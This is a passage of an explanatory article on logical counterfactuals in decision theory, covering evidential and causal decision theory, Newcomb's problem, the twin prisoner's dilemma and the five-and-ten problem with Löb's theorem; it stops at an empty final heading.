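# Logical counterfactuals: how an agent can reason about what would happen if its own decision procedure chose differently

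## What is being asked when a fixed program asks what else it could do?

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if an algorithm gave an output that it provably does not give. Such claims matter in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among options, when the agent is a program that can inspect its own code.

In the simplest case, a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, runs in a deterministic world. It can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill but not both, and its only goal is money, so it should obviously take the $10. But the code and the input already determine which bill it takes, just as the rules of arithmetic determine the sum of 6288 and 1048. If it takes the $10, anyone with the code and enough time could prove that it does, and the program itself may be able to prove it. "The program takes the $5" then contradicts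 something provable. Yet the reason to take the $10 depends on a comparison with what would have happened if the program had taken the $5.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask how to construct an imagined environment in which a deterministic part of it does something that it does not actually do. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) states the same problem in terms of functions. The decision algorithm is a function f that returns b on input x, and the agent wants to know what would happen if f(x) = c instead. Rewinding the world and rerunning it would not help, because a deterministic world plays out the same way every time.

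Philosophers have long argued over whether anyone could do otherwise in a world where the past and the laws of nature fix every action. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai posed a version of this question for machines. Dai asked readers of the web forum LessWrong to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its source code S and all its memories and data X, and to work out what follows if S returns Y instead of Z on input X. In August 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarized a similar theory he had been developing. In 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the problem as one that designers of highly capable AI systems would need to solve.

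### "Would" and the "if" of logic

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would happen if something, usually false, were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts two conditionals to show what is distinctive about counterfactuals. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows, since Oswald seems to have acted alone. Choices call for the second kind, because an agent considering the $5 wants to know what would happen if it took the money.

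Logic and mathematics mostly get by with a thinner "if". The material conditional, written A → B, is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. *Conditionals*, a set of course notes on modal logic, keeps it apart from both of the everyday kinds in the Kennedy pair. Two lines are enough to show the trouble with it:

1. A → B means the same as "not A, or B".
2. If A is false, "not A" is true, so "not A, or B" is true, whatever B is.

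For a dry match that nobody ever strikes, the counterfactual "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true, while "if I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false. Read as material conditionals, both are true simply because nobody struck the match. The same applies to the two bills. If the program takes the $10, then "if it takes the $5, it gets $5" is a true material conditional, but so are "if it takes the $5, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the $5, it gets a million dollars". The program therefore cannot use these conditionals to judge how good the $5 is. Relying on them can also lead to a bad choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that looks for proofs of such conditionals and ends up with the $5.

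A close relative of this fact is the principle of explosion, by which anything at all follows from a contradiction. It too takes two lines:

1. Suppose A and also not A. From A it follows that "A or B", whatever B is.
2. But not A. So B.

Suppose an agent has proved it will take the $10. If, to compare the options, it then assumes it takes the $5, its premises contradict each other, and it can derive any payoff from them.

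People seem to find some consequences of an impossible statement more plausible than others, even though in a purely formal sense they are all equally good. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the example of P = NP, the conjecture that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think the conjecture is false. If P equalled NP, the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. That sounds right, and it seems it would still sound right after somebody proved that P does not equal NP. Philosophers call a conditional whose if-clause is impossible a counterpossible, and logical counterfactuals are counterpossibles about the outputs of algorithms.

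Ordinary counterfactuals are not fully understood either. Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 that the match sentence keeps some facts, such as the oxygen and the dryness of the match, and drops others, such as the fact that the match stayed unlit. The rule for which facts to keep is hard to state without circularity. But we can at least describe someone striking the match without contradicting ourselves. We can't do the same for the program taking the $5, because its code, its input and the rules of computation together rule that out. To imagine it, we have to give up one of the three, or accept a contradiction and somehow prevent it from implying every other statement.

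### Outside the world and inside it

A decision procedure is the algorithm that takes an agent's information as input and gives its action as output. In the textbook account, a good procedure computes the expected utility of each action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability if the agent takes that action, then adding up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total. In symbols, the agent computes arg max f(a), the action a at which some scoring function f is greatest. The difficulty lies in interpreting "if the agent takes that action", and how difficult this is depends on the agent's relation to its environment.

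Demski and Garrabrant make the point with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, and he is clever enough to hold the entire game in his mind as a function from button presses to pixels. A function has a value for every input, including inputs nobody ever gives it, so Alexei can look up what each sequence of presses would do. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no such function, only an environment, and her own choice is one more fact about it. She will take one action, and if she comes to know which, nothing in the environment corresponds to her having taken another.

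Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning it is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant describe four features of such agents: they have no clearly defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about themselves, and they are made of the same kind of parts as everything around them. These features are related. For example, an environment much larger than the agent can contain copies of it, which would make it unclear where the agent's own output ends.

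Much of the standard theory of rational agents describes Alexei. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of a general learning agent, considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls this arrangement "decoupled agency" and adapts Hutter's theory to agents that predict their own behaviour along with the rest of the world.

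### Two rules and two problems

There are two standard ways to fill in the probability of an outcome "if the agent takes that action". Let A be an action, let S₁, S₂ and so on be the possible states of the world, and let U be the value of taking an action in a state. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\, U(A \wedge S_i)$$

Here P(S | A) is P(S and A) divided by P(A), so it is defined only when P(A) is not zero. The agent in effect picks the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken.

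Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(A > S_i)\, U(A \wedge S_i)$$

The expression A > S means "if the agent did A, S would hold", and CDT considers only what the action would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* traces this version of CDT, one of several, to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. The entry also gives a simple example of evidence without causal influence. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first toss does not affect the second.

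The two formulas usually agree. The classic case where they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which she has been right 99% of the time.

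An EDT agent treats its choice as strong evidence about what is in the box. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000, so the agent takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that the contents are already in place and its choice cannot alter them. If q is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. The agent therefore takes both and typically gets $1,000, because the predictor usually predicted this choice.

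The second problem is the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two identical deterministic programs play a single round. Each knows that the other is identical, and they cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each cares only about its own payoff. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein use, the payoffs are these, with the first program's number first:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
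|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under EDT, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, because the twin makes the same choice. Under CDT, the other program cooperates with some probability p that the choice does not affect, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Both programs therefore defect and get 1 each. Many decision theorists defend defecting. Lewis showed in 1979 that the case has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's move playing the role of the opaque box.

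The problem also arises with imperfect copies and predictors. Against an opponent that makes the same move as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite move otherwise, these payoffs give an expected 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting, if the agent takes this correlation into account. The literature calls a choice a Newcomblike problem when something in the world depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent's decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could face one when dealing with its own programmers, who know how it works and can often predict what it will do.

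### Three different suppositions

"What if this program had cooperated?" can mean at least three things in the twin dilemma, and they lead to different answers.

The question can be a supposition about a physical act. *Causal decision theories*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes the procedure: take the universe as it stands at the moment of acting, change only the act, and run the laws of physics forward. The machine on the left now cooperates, and the machine on the right does whatever it was going to do. This still involves an impossibility, even though it seems to be the option that changes the least. The two machines run the same deterministic program on the same input, so their outputs cannot differ, yet for every value of p the comparison includes cases in which they do. The procedure changes one machine's act and ignores the logical tie to the other machine.

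The supposition can also be about the algorithm's output wherever the algorithm runs. The agent then asks, in Yudkowsky and Soares's words, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" They compare an agent and a predictor's model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, and the comparison also fits the twins. Someone unsure what 6288 + 1048 equals still expects both calculators to give the same answer. On this supposition, the twins either both cooperate, for a payoff of 2, or both defect, for a payoff of 1, so the program cooperates. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, builds on this idea. Newcomb's problem works the same way, which is easiest to see when the problem itself is a program. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, an August 2010 LessWrong post by cousin_it, the world is a few lines of code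 that call the agent's function once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and again to work out the payout, so a different output would appear in both places.

It is less clear how far the change should spread. Dai distinguishes two kinds of consequence. If a program calls S as a subroutine, a different output from S changes what that program does next, and one can trace the difference step by step. Another program may never call S, but call some S′ that is logically equivalent to S, returns only the first bit of S's output, or matches S on only some inputs. Such programs also depend on S, but only through mathematics, and an agent that cannot work out all of mathematics will be unsure which of these dependencies exist. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm would violate by giving an output that it does not actually give, and how the violation would affect other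 algorithms, though they are not sure the question is meaningful.

The third reading, which supposes a different algorithm, is attractive because a machine can run other code without contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that asks how well it would do if it ran each of several alternative decision functions, then imitates the best. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor studied the function that the agent really has. If the agent supposes that its own code changes but the prediction doesn't, taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead, as it does for CDT. To keep the prediction tied to the choice, the agent has to suppose that the predictor treats the agent's actual function as if it behaved like the new one, which again means supposing that the actual function has a different output.

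One could instead imagine the swap happening earlier, before the predictor looked. That is coherent, and it is the question a designer faces when deciding what code to install. The answer depends on which machines the designer controls. Soares and Fallenstein observe that someone who can rewrite one twin after the copying, but before the game, should make it defect, while someone writing the code that both twins will run should not have it follow CDT. A program that is already deliberating is in neither position, since both machines already have their code and it only has to work out the output.

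## Why do evidential and causal decision theory not settle the matter?

EDT and CDT both let a deliberating program score actions it will not take. EDT conditions on the action, and CDT evaluates what the action would cause. Once the program knows enough about itself, EDT's score can be undefined, and CDT's score may be for a situation that could never arise.

### Conditioning on something that will not happen

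Suppose the program choosing between the two bills has worked out, correctly, that it takes the $10. It then gives probability zero to taking the $5. Let A be the claim that it takes the $5 and S the claim that it ends up with $5. To score the $5, EDT needs

$$P(S \mid A) = \frac{P(S \wedge A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

Every number x satisfies x × 0 = 0, so 0/0 has no definite value. In the full formula for EDT's expected utility, given by Sjölander (2026) in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, the probability of the act is the denominator of every term, so the whole sum is undefined when that probability is zero. A badly designed program that was certain to take the $5 would be equally unable to calculate the expected utility of taking the $10, so it couldn't use the formula to detect its mistake.

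Some theorists treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, which lets them condition on events of probability zero. But they must then specify these conditional probabilities, and the usual axioms give every statement probability 1 when the condition contradicts itself, which is the principle of explosion again.

Another repair is to keep the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein find this unsatisfactory. They describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Their example has no figures, so suppose that cosmic rays damage one machine in a million, that a damaged machine always takes the $10 and needs an $8 reset, and that an undamaged one always takes the $5.

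1. The probability of taking the $10 is 0.000001, so conditioning on it is legitimate.
2. The probability of damage given that the machine takes the $10 is 0.000001 / 0.000001, or 1.
3. Taking the $10 is therefore worth $10 − $8 = $2.
4. Taking the $5 means there was no damage, so it is worth $5.

EDT takes the $5, which confirms its initial belief that it would take the $10 only if a strike had damaged it. Making strikes rarer doesn't change this, because their probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the conditional probability and cancels. Yet an undamaged machine that took the $10 would have $10. The conditional probability reflects what could lead the machine to take the $10, but the machine needs to know what would happen if it did.

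The answer changes if an undamaged machine can also take the $10. If it did so once in a thousand times, for reasons unrelated to damage, the probability of damage given that action would fall to about 0.001, and the action would be worth about $9.99. This is one reason to use exploration, in which an agent deliberately takes each action now and then.

David Lewis complained that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", and Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who could exploit EDT agents. Ellery Eells replied that an agent with enough self-knowledge would mostly be safe, because its choice would tell it nothing new. But in the cosmic-ray case, self-knowledge brings back the first problem. A machine that has checked its hardware and found no damage knows that it will take the $5, so taking the $10 has probability zero.

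### Cutting an action off from its causes

A causal graph can make CDT precise. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and an equation that sets each variable's value based on the variables pointing to it. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl, 1995) explains the method with a firing squad. A captain signals whether to shoot a prisoner. Bob, one of the riflemen, fires if and only if the captain signals to shoot. The prisoner dies if Bob fires or if the captain gives that signal, since the other riflemen obey it too. Bob fired and the prisoner died. Would the prisoner have lived if Bob had not fired?

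1. Use what happened to work out the starting conditions. Bob fired, so the captain gave the signal.
2. Delete the equation that ties Bob's firing to the signal, and set "Bob fires" to false. Leave every other equation alone.
3. Recompute everything that depends on Bob. The captain still gave the signal, so the other riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies.

The second step is called a causal intervention. Without it, "Bob did not fire" would imply that the captain had not given the signal, and therefore that the prisoner lived.

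Intervention avoids both of EDT's problems. It doesn't require dividing by the probability of the action, so even an action with probability zero gets a score. In the cosmic-ray case, setting the action to "take the $10" removes the link between the action and the damage. The probability of damage stays at one in a million, so the expected value of taking the $10 is very nearly $10.

But the method needs a graph in which the agent's action is a single node, and Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT includes no procedure for constructing one. An accurate description of a machine contains transistors or smaller parts, none of which is marked as the action. People can usually draw a boundary by hand, but this is difficult when an agent spreads itself over several machines, and a crude boundary may leave out something that matters. They give the example of an agent that might overheat, choosing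 among actions that need different amounts of computation. A graph that replaces the agent's transistors with one node may omit the heat they produce.

A correct boundary would still not resolve the twin prisoner's dilemma. The graph has a node for each machine's move, with arrows from both to the first machine's payoff. Intervening on the first machine's move doesn't change the second machine's, so CDT uses the same probability p that the second machine cooperates whichever move it evaluates. Cooperating then scores 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p, and defecting scores 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. The 0 and the 3 are payoffs for outcomes in which the machines move differently, which their shared program rules out.

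Adding the shared code to the graph as a common cause of both moves doesn't fix this. The intervention cuts the link between the code and the first twin's move, just as it cut the link between the captain and Bob. This makes sense for Bob, because a rifleman can disobey or his rifle can jam. The corresponding event for the first twin is a fault that overrides its output after the program has finished. CDT therefore evaluates what would happen if the twin malfunctioned, but the twin is trying to decide what to output when it works properly.

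### The case for defecting

Many causal theorists accept the calculation and the conclusion. Defecting earns one more unit of payoff than cooperating, whatever the other machine does. The figure 2p + 1 reflects that advantage and doesn't predict that one twin will exploit the other. Two defectors get 1 each because each faced a defector, and neither could have changed that by cooperating.

Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, gave a new defence of this view in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (August 2026). Two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Each can defect by secretly replacing the payment she arranged with $1,000 for herself. Suppose Alice thinks that cooperating would raise her probability that Sue cooperates by a small amount, and that defecting would lower it by the same amount. EDT tells her to cooperate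 if that amount is greater than 0.0005, but Neal thinks she should defect. If many such embezzlers come from one population and are paired by chance, cooperators meet as many cooperators as defectors do, and finish $1,000 worse off on average. If they come from several groups, some more cooperative than others, cooperators may well do better on average. Neal still recommends defecting, because nobody controls which group she belongs to, and he attributes the feeling that this is wrong to moral intuition.

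This is a good argument about people who resemble each other, but it weakens as the resemblance becomes exact. When each program plays its own copy, cooperators meet cooperators and get 2, while defectors meet defectors and get 1. A defender can repeat that nobody chooses her group, but a twin's group is the set of machines running its program, and the twin is still working out what that program outputs.

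Neal argues that a CDT agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by simulating the agent's thoughts, because the agent can't tell whether it is the real participant or the simulation. Taking one box costs $1,000 if the agent is real, but if it is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. At even odds, the expected gain is $499,500. This argument assumes that the simulation cares about the real participant's money. It does not carry over to the twins, who know that they are both real players and care only about their own payoffs. Even if a twin is unsure which machine it is, defecting still has the higher expected payoff under CDT.

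He also argues against treating an agent and its simulations as one chooser, because they need not all do the same thing. If the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and the agents can randomize, the best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983, which earns eight cents more than always taking one box. However, his calculation has every copy use the same probability, and the deterministic twins have no random element that could make them differ.

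### A bet on the distant past

Philosophers met the same difficulty when thinking about determinism. If the past and the laws of nature together fix what a person does, then her doing otherwise would require a different past or a broken law. She may still have options, however. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, contrasts someone falling from a helicopter with someone reaching a fork on a hike. The hiker's turn depends on her beliefs and desires, and with some different beliefs or desires she would have gone the other way. That is enough for decision theory even if determinism is true. This settles which acts count as options, but not what else would have been different if she had taken the other path.

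Lewis answered that the past would have been the same until just before the act, when a "small miracle" would have occurred. For example, to judge what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the button on his washing machine, we imagine a world exactly like ours until a moment before he presses it. One extra neuron then fires in his brain, in violation of our laws of nature, and events follow those laws from there. Most causal decision theorists rely on counterfactuals of roughly this kind, in which the past does not depend on what the agent chooses.

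Arif Ahmed used that feature to argue against CDT in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. In his example, Suzie believes in determinism and must either raise her hand to accept Bet 1 or lower it to accept Bet 2. Both bets concern the proposition P that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
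|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Let q be her probability for P. Nothing she does now can affect the world of 10 million BC, so CDT uses the same q for both bets. Bet 1 is worth 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1, and Bet 2 is worth q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10, so Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever q is. But if she takes Bet 1 by raising her hand, P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2 by lowering it, P is true and she wins $1. CDT has her take Bet 1 even though she knows beforehand that she will lose, while EDT has her take Bet 2.

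The structure matches that of the twin dilemma. Two of the four boxes in the table are impossible, and CDT's preference depends on both. Ahmed argues that deleting those boxes abandons CDT. Before she decides, Suzie gives P some probability above zero, and a theory that treats P as beyond her influence has to give it the same probability under either act.

Giving up determinism doesn't remove the problem either. Ahmed describes laws under which the past state matches the act only 80% of the time, and adjusts the stakes to $3 and $1. CDT again prefers the first bet, whatever the past state was. By his figures, that bet loses 20 cents on average and the other gains 20 cents.

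How much this counts against CDT depends partly on intuition. Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2, including causal theorists, who denied that CDT implies otherwise. Wolfgang Schwarz has since disagreed, writing in the blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws* that raising the hand seems to him the better choice.

### Keeping the laws in place

Schwarz takes a different case of Ahmed's more seriously. A scientist is almost certain that a set of deterministic laws, L, is true. She must end a paper by either endorsing or denying L, and she cares only about being right. She should obviously endorse L. Suppose she does, and L is true. On Lewis's account, if she had denied L instead, a small miracle would have occurred, L would have been false, and her denial would have been correct. So denying L would succeed whenever endorsing it would, and CDT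 permits the denial however strong her evidence for L.

Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, keep CDT's rule but change the counterfactuals. One of their proposals allows impossible worlds, in which the scientist does something that the actual past and laws rule out, even though both still hold. In the nearest such world where she denies L, L is still true, so she is wrong. Their alternative avoids impossible worlds by treating the bet as being about the actual world's laws, which are the same whatever laws hold in the imagined world. They reject keeping the laws and changing the past, because that fails in the same way for a scientist who is confident of some claim about history.

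Neither change helps Suzie, because Bet 1 still beats Bet 2 in each column when the past and the laws are both held fixed. For her case, Sandgren and Williamson use a rule from their earlier paper, *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020). The agent ignores any outcome that it knows would require a broken law, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and then applies CDT. This leaves only the $1 loss for Bet 1 and the $1 win for Bet 2, so Suzie lowers her hand. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, no outcome is ruled out, so an agent who follows the rule still takes both boxes.

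Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that causal decision theory recommends two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. The twin prisoner's dilemma gives some reason to share this doubt. The twins know that they run the same deterministic code, so it seems they should ignore the two outcomes in which their choices differ. Cooperating then yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so a theory built to preserve causal reasoning appears to recommend cooperation.

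The two bills raise a more basic problem. Suppose a program has read its own code and is certain, for whatever reason, that it takes the $5. Every outcome in which it takes the $10 would then require a broken law or a different past. If the program ignores all of those outcomes, it has nothing left to rescale and gets 0/0 again. Sandgren and Williamson forbid any act that has no outcomes left, so the program may not take the $10. Using impossible worlds alone would let it score the $10 correctly, but that approach gives Suzie the wrong bet. The agent therefore has to consider some impossible outcomes and ignore others, and these theories give a program that knows its own output no way to tell which kind it is facing.

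Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT, and that some of the supposed counterexamples are really problems for theories of counterfactuals. That seems right about the scientist, since CDT handles that case well under a different account of counterfactuals. But the argument is less help to someone building an agent, who needs that account as well as the decision rule.

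### Can an agent predict the choice it is making?

Another response is to deny that a deliberating agent should assign any probability to its own choice. An example from Williamson and Sandgren makes this attractive. A bet costs $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually don't, and turning it down costs nothing. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that you will bet. CDT then values betting at 0.1 × −$10 plus 0.9 × $100, or $89, and recommends a bet that is bound to lose. Williamson and Sandgren blame CDT for giving weight to the impossible payout, but one could just as naturally blame the assumption that you should assign a 10% probability to your own choice.

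Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi both held that an agent should not use such probabilities while it deliberates. One reason is that the agent doesn't need them, since it should pick the best option however likely it was to pick it. Another is that betting, a common way to measure belief, fails to measure these probabilities. Suppose the program with the two bills can buy a ticket that pays $6 if it takes the $5. With the ticket, it would get $11 from taking the $5 and only $10 from taking the other bill, so it would pay up to $1 for the ticket even if it had been certain before the offer that it would take the $10. The price reflects what the program can bring about, not what it expected to do. Levi added that someone already certain she will not do something no longer regards it as open to her, so she has nothing left to deliberate about.

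Alan Hájek, James Joyce and others argue that an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts while deliberating. The ticket example shows that bets measure these probabilities badly, but it doesn't prove that the agent lacks them. People have beliefs about what they will do next week and what others will do now, and it would be odd if an agent's beliefs about its own act vanished when it started deliberating and returned when it stopped. Some causal decision theorists also use these probabilities to model deliberation as a process in which an agent re-evaluates its options as it becomes steadily more confident about its choice.

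If Spohn and Levi are right, the agent has no P(A), so EDT cannot run into a zero denominator. But the agent would still need the probability of each outcome given each act, and it could not calculate these by dividing by P(A). Their view is also harder to apply to programs than to people. A designer can leave a program's own action out of the things it assigns probabilities to, but if the program reasons about the world by proving theorems, and its own code is part of that world, it may still prove a theorem about what it will do.

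## How can an agent prove that the better option is worse?

A program that reasons by proving theorems can prove, without any logical error, that taking the $10 bill would bring it nothing, and then take the $5 because of that proof. This is the five-and-ten problem. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, an early account, came out of a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and describes agents that take an action only after proving that it achieves a goal. Demski and Garrabrant present the problem with two short programs. In the version below, k is the length of the longest proof that the agent checks.

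```
Universe:
    if Agent returns 10, return 10
    if Agent returns 5, return 5

Agent:
    for every proof of at most k characters:
        if it proves, for some x and y among 0, 5 and 10,
               "(Agent = 5 → Universe = x) and
                (Agent = 10 → Universe = y)"
           and x is greater than y:
               return 5
    return 10
```

The universe pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, and takes the $10 if it finds none. If k is large enough, the search succeeds and the agent takes the $5, even though the $10 is worth more.

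### Proofs about proofs

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. It consists of axioms, such as "zero does not come after any number", and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A statement is provable if some proof ends with it, even if nobody has written that proof down.

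PA is about numbers, but it can also express facts about proofs and programs. Kurt Gödel showed how to give every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores a text file as a string of zeros and ones. Checking whether a number codes a proof of a statement A is then a mechanical calculation. As an article in the journal Inference explains, "A is provable" becomes the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of A", which logicians write as □A. "This program returns 5" becomes a sentence of arithmetic in a similar way.

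The agent's code also has to refer to the agent's own output. A program cannot contain its own full text, because that text would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. Quining avoids this regress by having the program store a template with a gap in it, then reconstruct its complete source by putting a quoted copy of the template into the gap. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's generalizes the method, and *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb Axiom* describes the result as a function with access to a full copy of its own source code. The agent and the universe can refer to each other in the same way.

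### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. In symbols:

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

This is surprising because "if P is provable, then P is true" looks like something PA should be able to prove about any P. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, as an example. If PA could prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

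The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Logicians can construct such a sentence by a method much like quining.

1. If S is provable, then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
2. If S is provable, PA can also prove that it is, by checking the proof.
3. So if S is provable, P is provable. PA can prove this.
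4. By assumption, PA proves "if P is provable, then P". It therefore proves "if S is provable, then P".
5. That conditional is equivalent to S, so PA has now proved S.
6. PA can check this proof of S, so it proves "S is provable", and from that it proves P.

The fourth line requires that PA prove the conditional about P, not just that the conditional be true. A puzzle in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* shows why the difference matters. If the theorem is misread as "if □P → P is true, then P is true", it implies that every unprovable statement is true, including 2 = 1.

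The theorem also shows that some sentences are provable even though they seem to have nothing supporting them but themselves. *Gödel II*, a set of university lecture slides by Norrish, discusses a sentence H that is equivalent to "H is provable". PA proves half of this equivalence, "if H is provable, then H", so by Löb's theorem it also proves H.

### The argument line by line

MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem. LaVictoire says the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe, as the five-and-ten agent does. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0".

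1. Suppose P is provable, with a proof short enough for the search to reach.
2. The agent finds a proof that ranks the $5 higher, since 5 is greater than 0, and returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, simply because its if-clause is false.
5. Both halves hold, so P is true. All of this follows from the code of the two programs, so PA can prove "if P is provable, then P".
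6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

This reasoning is valid if the search meets the conditions discussed below. P is true, and PA has proved nothing false. PA can also prove "if the agent takes $10 it gets $10" directly from the universe's code. This does not contradict P, because the two statements together imply only that the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof of P a spurious proof. It is a valid proof that an action has a bad result, but its conclusion is true only because the agent does not take that action.

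The agent's decision rule is at fault because it treats a material conditional as if it showed what would happen if the agent took the $10. To make the agent take the $5, a proof must give the $10 a payoff y below 10. But the universe's code gives it a payoff of exactly 10, so any such proof also implies that the agent doesn't take the $10 and therefore takes the $5. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that the program makes the agent take the $5 if it can prove that it will. Löb's theorem implies that any rule of this form yields a proof that the agent will take the action, however bad the action is.

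### More time, shorter proofs, less certainty

Giving the agent more time to think doesn't help. An agent with a very small k finds no proof and takes the $10 by default, while a more thorough agent finds the spurious proof. Further reasoning confirms P, because P is true. Experience doesn't correct the agent either, since it never takes the $10 and so never sees the payoff.

The program above treats the two bills differently, because only a proof in favour of the $5 can end its search early. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that checks shorter proofs first and acts as soon as it finds one in favour of either bill. This agent takes the $10 in the simple universe, because the correct payoffs for both bills are easy to read from two lines of code.

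This depends on the universe being simple. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* considers a universe where one action gives 5 and anything else gives 10, then adds a complicated computation that runs before the universe returns the 10. A genuine proof that the 10 is better now has to work through that computation. A spurious proof stays about the same length, because it shows that the agent never reaches that part of the code, so the proof can ignore what happens there. If the genuine proof grows to a million characters while the spurious one takes only ten thousand, searching for short proofs first leads the agent to the wrong action.

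The same post shows that an agent can choose the worse action even if it checks proofs correctly. Its agent receives a proof from a separate program, verifies it, and takes the action the proof shows to be best. That program searches only for a proof that the worse action is best. Such a proof exists by Löb's theorem, and it passes the agent's check because it is valid.

Uncertainty about the situation often doesn't help either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95%. Suppose that in the other 5% of cases the agent correctly values the bills at $5 and $10, and that it weights its estimates by these probabilities. If P is provable, the agent values the $5 at 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 5 = $5 and the $10 at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = $0.50. It takes the $5, which makes P true, and Löb's theorem applies as before. With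 these payoffs, the argument fails only if the agent's confidence is 50% or lower. Uncertainty about its own action, rather than its situation, raises the separate problems of agents that use probabilities.

### Does a provable statement get found?

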